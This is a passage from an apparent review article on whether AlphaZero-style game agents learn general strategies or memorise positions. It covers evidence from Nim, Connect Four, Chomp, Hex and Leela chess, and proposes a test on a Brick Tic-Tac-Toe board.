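| Heaps | Possible positions | Simulations per move | Value estimate picks the right winner | Policy prior's top move |
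|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 50 | About 90% | Far better than chance |
| 6 | 46,080 | 60 | Just over 60% | Less far above chance |
| 7 | 645,120 | 100 | About 50%, no better than guessing | Close to chance |

Two positions on the five-heap board show how narrow the agent's skill could be. At the usual start, the winning move is to take all nine counters from the largest heap, and the policy prior gave that move 97.9%. If two counters are missing from the heap of seven, the winning move is to take seven from the largest heap, but the prior gave 97.4% to taking eight, which loses. The search did not correct the mistake even with more than four million simulations. Based on the reported percentages, it tried the winning move only about nine times, probably because the network also misjudged the position after that move.

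Two control experiments on the five-heap board helped to find the cause. In the first, Zhou and Riis replaced the network with a lookup table that stored a separate policy and value for each position. The table reached about 80% accuracy, and its choice of moves was about twice as accurate as the network's. A lookup table can only memorise, so memorising worked better than the network's generalisation on a board this small. In the second experiment, each player owned some of the heaps and could take counters only from those. The best plan is then to take one counter at a time, and the network learned it within ten rounds of training. Zhou and Riis conclude that parity was the obstacle, but the second game is so much easier that the network would probably have learned it whether or not they were right.

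Nim is an extreme case. Brick Tic-Tac-Toe gives a network many partial clues, such as rows of three, so its agents are much more likely to learn something general. In both games, though, a confident, correct opening is weak evidence of how well an agent would play from a position one move away.

### Connect Four and Chomp against an oracle

*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) compares AlphaZero agents with oracles in Connect Four and Chomp. Chomp starts with a rectangle of squares. Players take turns removing a square along with everything below it and to its right, and whoever takes the top-left square loses.

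Kong and colleagues trained each kind of agent three times and had it play 60 full games against itself. They also tested it on positions reached by random legal moves. The table shows how often the agent chose a move that the oracle rated best, first after ordinary self-play and then after training that included the oracle's answers. For Chomp, the table includes only positions with a winning move.

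| Game | Training | In its own games | In sampled positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | Self-play only | 78.5% (1,700 of 2,165) | 58.9% (33 of 56) |
| Connect Four | With oracle labels | 84.9% (1,828 of 2,153) | 76.8% (43 of 56) |
| Chomp, 9×10 | Self-play only | 60.9% (487 of 800) | 50.0% (17 of 34) |
| Chomp, 9×10 | With oracle labels | 94.8% (1,065 of 1,123) | 100% (34 of 34) |
| Chomp, 10×11 | Self-play only | 47.4% (484 of 1,021) | 40.0% (14 of 35) |
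| Chomp, 10×11 | With oracle labels | 100% (793 of 793) | 82.9% (29 of 35) |

Agents trained by self-play alone did worse in sampled positions in all three cases. The Connect Four gap of about 20 points is probably too large to be chance, since 56 positions give a margin of error of about 13 points. The Chomp gaps of 11 and 7 points could be chance, since they are well within the margins of error for samples of 34 and 35 positions.

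The two sets of positions may also differ in difficulty. The Connect Four games averaged 36 moves on a 42-space board, so many positions came late, when few columns were open and a good move was easy to find. Scoring a random player on both sets would show how much of the gap comes from difficulty. The oracle also rated faster wins and slower losses higher, so a move that still won could count as a mistake.

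The Connect Four agents usually made their first mistake on the first or second move, and none of the 60 games was free of mistakes. Each agent had trained on only 14,000 games. The result therefore shows uneven skill in moderately trained agents and is weak evidence about agents that have mastered their usual start.

The oracle labels added a term to the training loss that pushed the policy prior towards the oracle's moves. Self-play and search stayed the same. In Connect Four, the labels delayed the first mistake to about the sixth move and narrowed the gap between the two sets of positions from 20 points to 8. So self-play had been producing poor training data. One reason is that a player sometimes wins from a lost position because the opponent blunders, and training then marks the position as a win. This happened with 117 of the 814 lost positions in the Connect Four games. Another remedy,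 showing the network the last three positions instead of one, did not help in Chomp.

The labelled agent on the 10×11 Chomp board comes closest to being a champion without being an expert. It made no mistakes in 60 games from the usual start, but chose a losing move in 6 of 35 sampled positions. Kong and colleagues suggest that perfect play may have kept it away from such positions. The pattern did not hold on the 9×10 board, where the labelled agent did slightly better in sampled positions than in its own games.

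Ordinary AlphaZero agents also played perfectly in sample games on square Chomp boards. They followed the winning plan, which is to take the square diagonally next to the poisoned one, leaving one row and one column of equal length, and then copy the opponent's moves on the other side. The sample games can't show whether the agents learned this strategy or memorized the right moves, because only 81 positions are possible after the opening on a 9×9 board, few enough to learn one by one.

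*Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* tested every legal Tic-Tac-Toe position, so its results there don't depend on which positions were sampled. AlphaZero's value estimates were least accurate in positions it had rarely or never visited in training, though the search hid these errors during play.

### Look-ahead inside Leela's network

Some of the evidence for strategy comes from looking inside a network. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) studied a Leela network without its tree search. A network that only matched the current position to a stored move would not need to represent the moves that follow. Cruz, building on earlier work by Jenner and colleagues, looked for traces of those moves inside the network on thousands of chess puzzles, each with a single best line of play.

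One method, activation patching, tests whether the network uses the information it holds about a particular square:

1. Alter the puzzle slightly so that the original best move is no longer right.
2. Run the network on the altered puzzle and record its internal values for one square.
3. Run it on the original puzzle, but replace that square's values with the recorded ones.
4. Measure how far the probability of the correct move falls.

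In many puzzles, the probability fell sharply when Cruz patched the square where the player's second move would land, although no piece had moved yet. Patching the square for the player's third move also had an effect in most puzzle types that ran that long. This shows that the network uses the information it contains about later moves.

A second method, probing, trains a small classifier to predict a future move from the network's internal values. The predictions became less accurate for more distant moves. For the player's fourth move, the seventh counting both sides, they were poor but still better than predictions made from the internal values of a network with random weights, so their accuracy cannot have come entirely from the classifier.

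The third method, ablation, switches off one connection at a time. It identified a component that passes information from the squares of later moves back to the square of the first move. The component worked on similar patterns whether they came early or late in the line, which suggests a reusable procedure. In 609 puzzles with two good first moves, disturbing a later square in one line often made the network favour the other, as expected if it was comparing the two lines.

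Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't separate true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. They also used ordinary chess, and Cruz leaves modified versions of the game to future work. So the results are evidence against simple memorization of moves, but they don't show that the look-ahead would still work from a changed starting position.

### Hex concepts that an agent represents and uses

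Lovering, Forde and colleagues, in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, studied one of Jones's AlphaZero agents on a 9×9 Hex board. They tested nine patterns that people teach to beginners. The simplest is the bridge, two stones with two empty cells between them. If the opponent plays in one of the cells, the player connects the stones by playing in the other.

To test whether the network represented certain Hex patterns, researchers generated 2,500 boards for each pattern, some with it and some without, and trained a simple classifier on the network's internal values. As a control, they rearranged the cells of every board in the same way and trained a second classifier. The rearranged boards held the same information, but the pattern no longer meant anything in Hex. The classifiers did better on the real boards for most patterns, so the network had learned something about the structure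 of Hex and wasn't just passing on the locations of the stones.

A network could represent a bridge without ever using it, so Lovering and colleagues built 100 more boards for each pattern, varying the pattern's position and adding random stones. The opponent attacked the pattern, and the agent would lose unless it replied correctly. By the end of training, the agent could use all the connecting patterns to win.

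An agent that had stored only whole boards would have failed these tests, because the experimenters made up new boards for them. The agent could still have stored small local patterns, but understanding a bridge mostly means knowing its local pattern. However, every test required the agent to stop an opponent who was about to win. Lovering and colleagues also did not test whether errors in the network's representation of a pattern caused errors in play.

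The agent was weaker on dead cells, which can't affect the result no matter who fills them. In about a quarter of the tests, it wasted a move on one. Wasted moves don't change the result of a game that is already decided, so self-play did little to discourage them.

### Rotated and mirrored chess positions

An agent that judges a position only by how the pieces relate to one another should give the same evaluation when the board is turned round. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, tested this on Leela with 400 simulations per position. They generated 200,000 positions without pawns or castling, so that the board had no fixed direction, and rotated or reflected each one in seven ways. They also took 400,000 positions from master-level games and swapped the two sides' colours and places.

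The table gives changes on the usual scale from −1 to +1. The first column of results uses the largest change among the seven versions.

| Change in evaluation | Rotated or reflected | Sides swapped |
|---|---|---|
| More than 0.05 | 20.2% | 0.4% |
| More than 0.1 | 6.1% | 0.07% |
| More than 0.25 | 0.6% | 0.01% |
| More than 0.5 | 0.09% | Under 0.01% |

Leela mostly gave similar evaluations to equivalent positions, which would be hard to explain if it had learned a separate evaluation for each arrangement of pieces. But its evaluations depended to some extent on which squares the pieces stood on. For about 180 of the 200,000 pawnless positions, the evaluation changed by more than half a point between equivalent versions.

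The columns may differ for several reasons. Taking the largest of seven changes makes a large value more likely, and random positions without pawns are rarer in real games than master-level positions. AlphaZero-style programs also often show the network the board from the perspective of the player to move. When they do, swapping the sides barely changes the network's input.

Search made Leela more consistent. Fluri and colleagues also checked whether Leela's evaluation stayed the same after its recommended move, as it should if the move is best. With the network alone, the evaluation changed by more than 0.25 in 11.2% of positions. That share fell to 0.2% with 400 simulations and to 0.03% with 3,200. Consistent evaluations can still be inaccurate, because an agent can misjudge the position in the same way before and after the move.

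### A strategy and a habit in one network

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* provides the clearest evidence that strategy and habit can coexist. It examined the same Leela network that Jenner and colleagues had studied, reading off the move the network would choose after each of its 15 layers. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer gave the winning move but the final output was a different move, even though the look-ahead described above was still working.

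Most of the abandoned solutions were sacrifices, and in 68% of cases the network replaced them with quiet moves. The later layers seemed to favour safe play. To test this, the researchers adjusted the network's internal values so that the opponent's threats had less influence on its moves. It then solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong by abandoning the solution. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the adjusted network solved 519 that it had previously missed, but failed 129 that it had previously solved.

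The preference for safe moves is probably sound in most of the positions Leela trains on. When the researchers tested these puzzles with the search that produces Leela's training data, an average of 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move. So if the puzzles had come up in training, the network would have learned to keep the solution. They probably never did, and the preference for safe moves overrode the solution the network had calculated.

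An agent can have both memory and strategy, because the same network can learn some things that apply to one position, others that apply to every position with the brick at D4, and others that apply to any board where the rules hold. The Hex agent used bridges well but wasted moves on dead cells. The networks that played Chess960 without search lost much of their strength but still played far better than chance. In Brick Tic-Tac-Toe, a similar habit would be ignoring the centre.

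Running the same search with a trained and an untrained network can show how much of an agent's skill is general. Suppose the trained agent finds the best move in 90% of positions with the brick at D4 and 60% with it at E5, while the untrained one finds it in 30% of both. Training added 60 percentage points at D4 and 30 at E5, so half of its benefit carried over to E5.

### Observations that would tell them apart

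The comparison is fair only if the two sets of positions are equally hard, and the main weakness of the Connect Four result is that they may not be. In Brick Tic-Tac-Toe, the experimenters could place the same pieces on both boards, leave D4 and E5 empty except for the brick, and keep only the pairs in which an oracle gives the same best moves. Any drop in accuracy with the brick at E5 would then come from its new place in the network's input, not from a harder problem. Mid-game positions would be easier for the oracle to solve.

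| Observation with the brick at E5 | If the skill is tied to D4 | If the skill is general |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the best move is the same on both boards | Falls towards the untrained network's | Stays about the same |
| Accuracy when the new brick changes the best move | The agent keeps choosing the D4 answer | The agent changes its move |
| Response to an open row of three | Depends on which squares the row uses | Blocks it in time anywhere on the board |
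| Simulations needed to find the best move | As many as with an untrained network, or more | Far fewer |
| Extra training needed to win at E5 | About as much as starting from scratch | A small fraction of that |

A mixed result is likely, and the pattern of failures would help explain it. If accuracy fell only when lines through D4 or E5 mattered, the agent would have a general skill with a specific gap. If accuracy fell even in matched positions where those squares were irrelevant, the unfamiliar input would be disrupting the network as a whole.

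To find out why an agent missed a block, researchers could train a classifier to detect threats from the network's internal values on D4 boards, then apply it to threats through the centre on the E5 board. If the classifier detected a threat that the agent failed to block, the network would contain the relevant information but the agent would not have used it, as with Leela's abandoned solutions. If it detected nothing, the network might not represent the threat, or might represent it in a form the classifier had not learned to detect. Training a second classifier on E5 boards would help distinguish these two possibilities.
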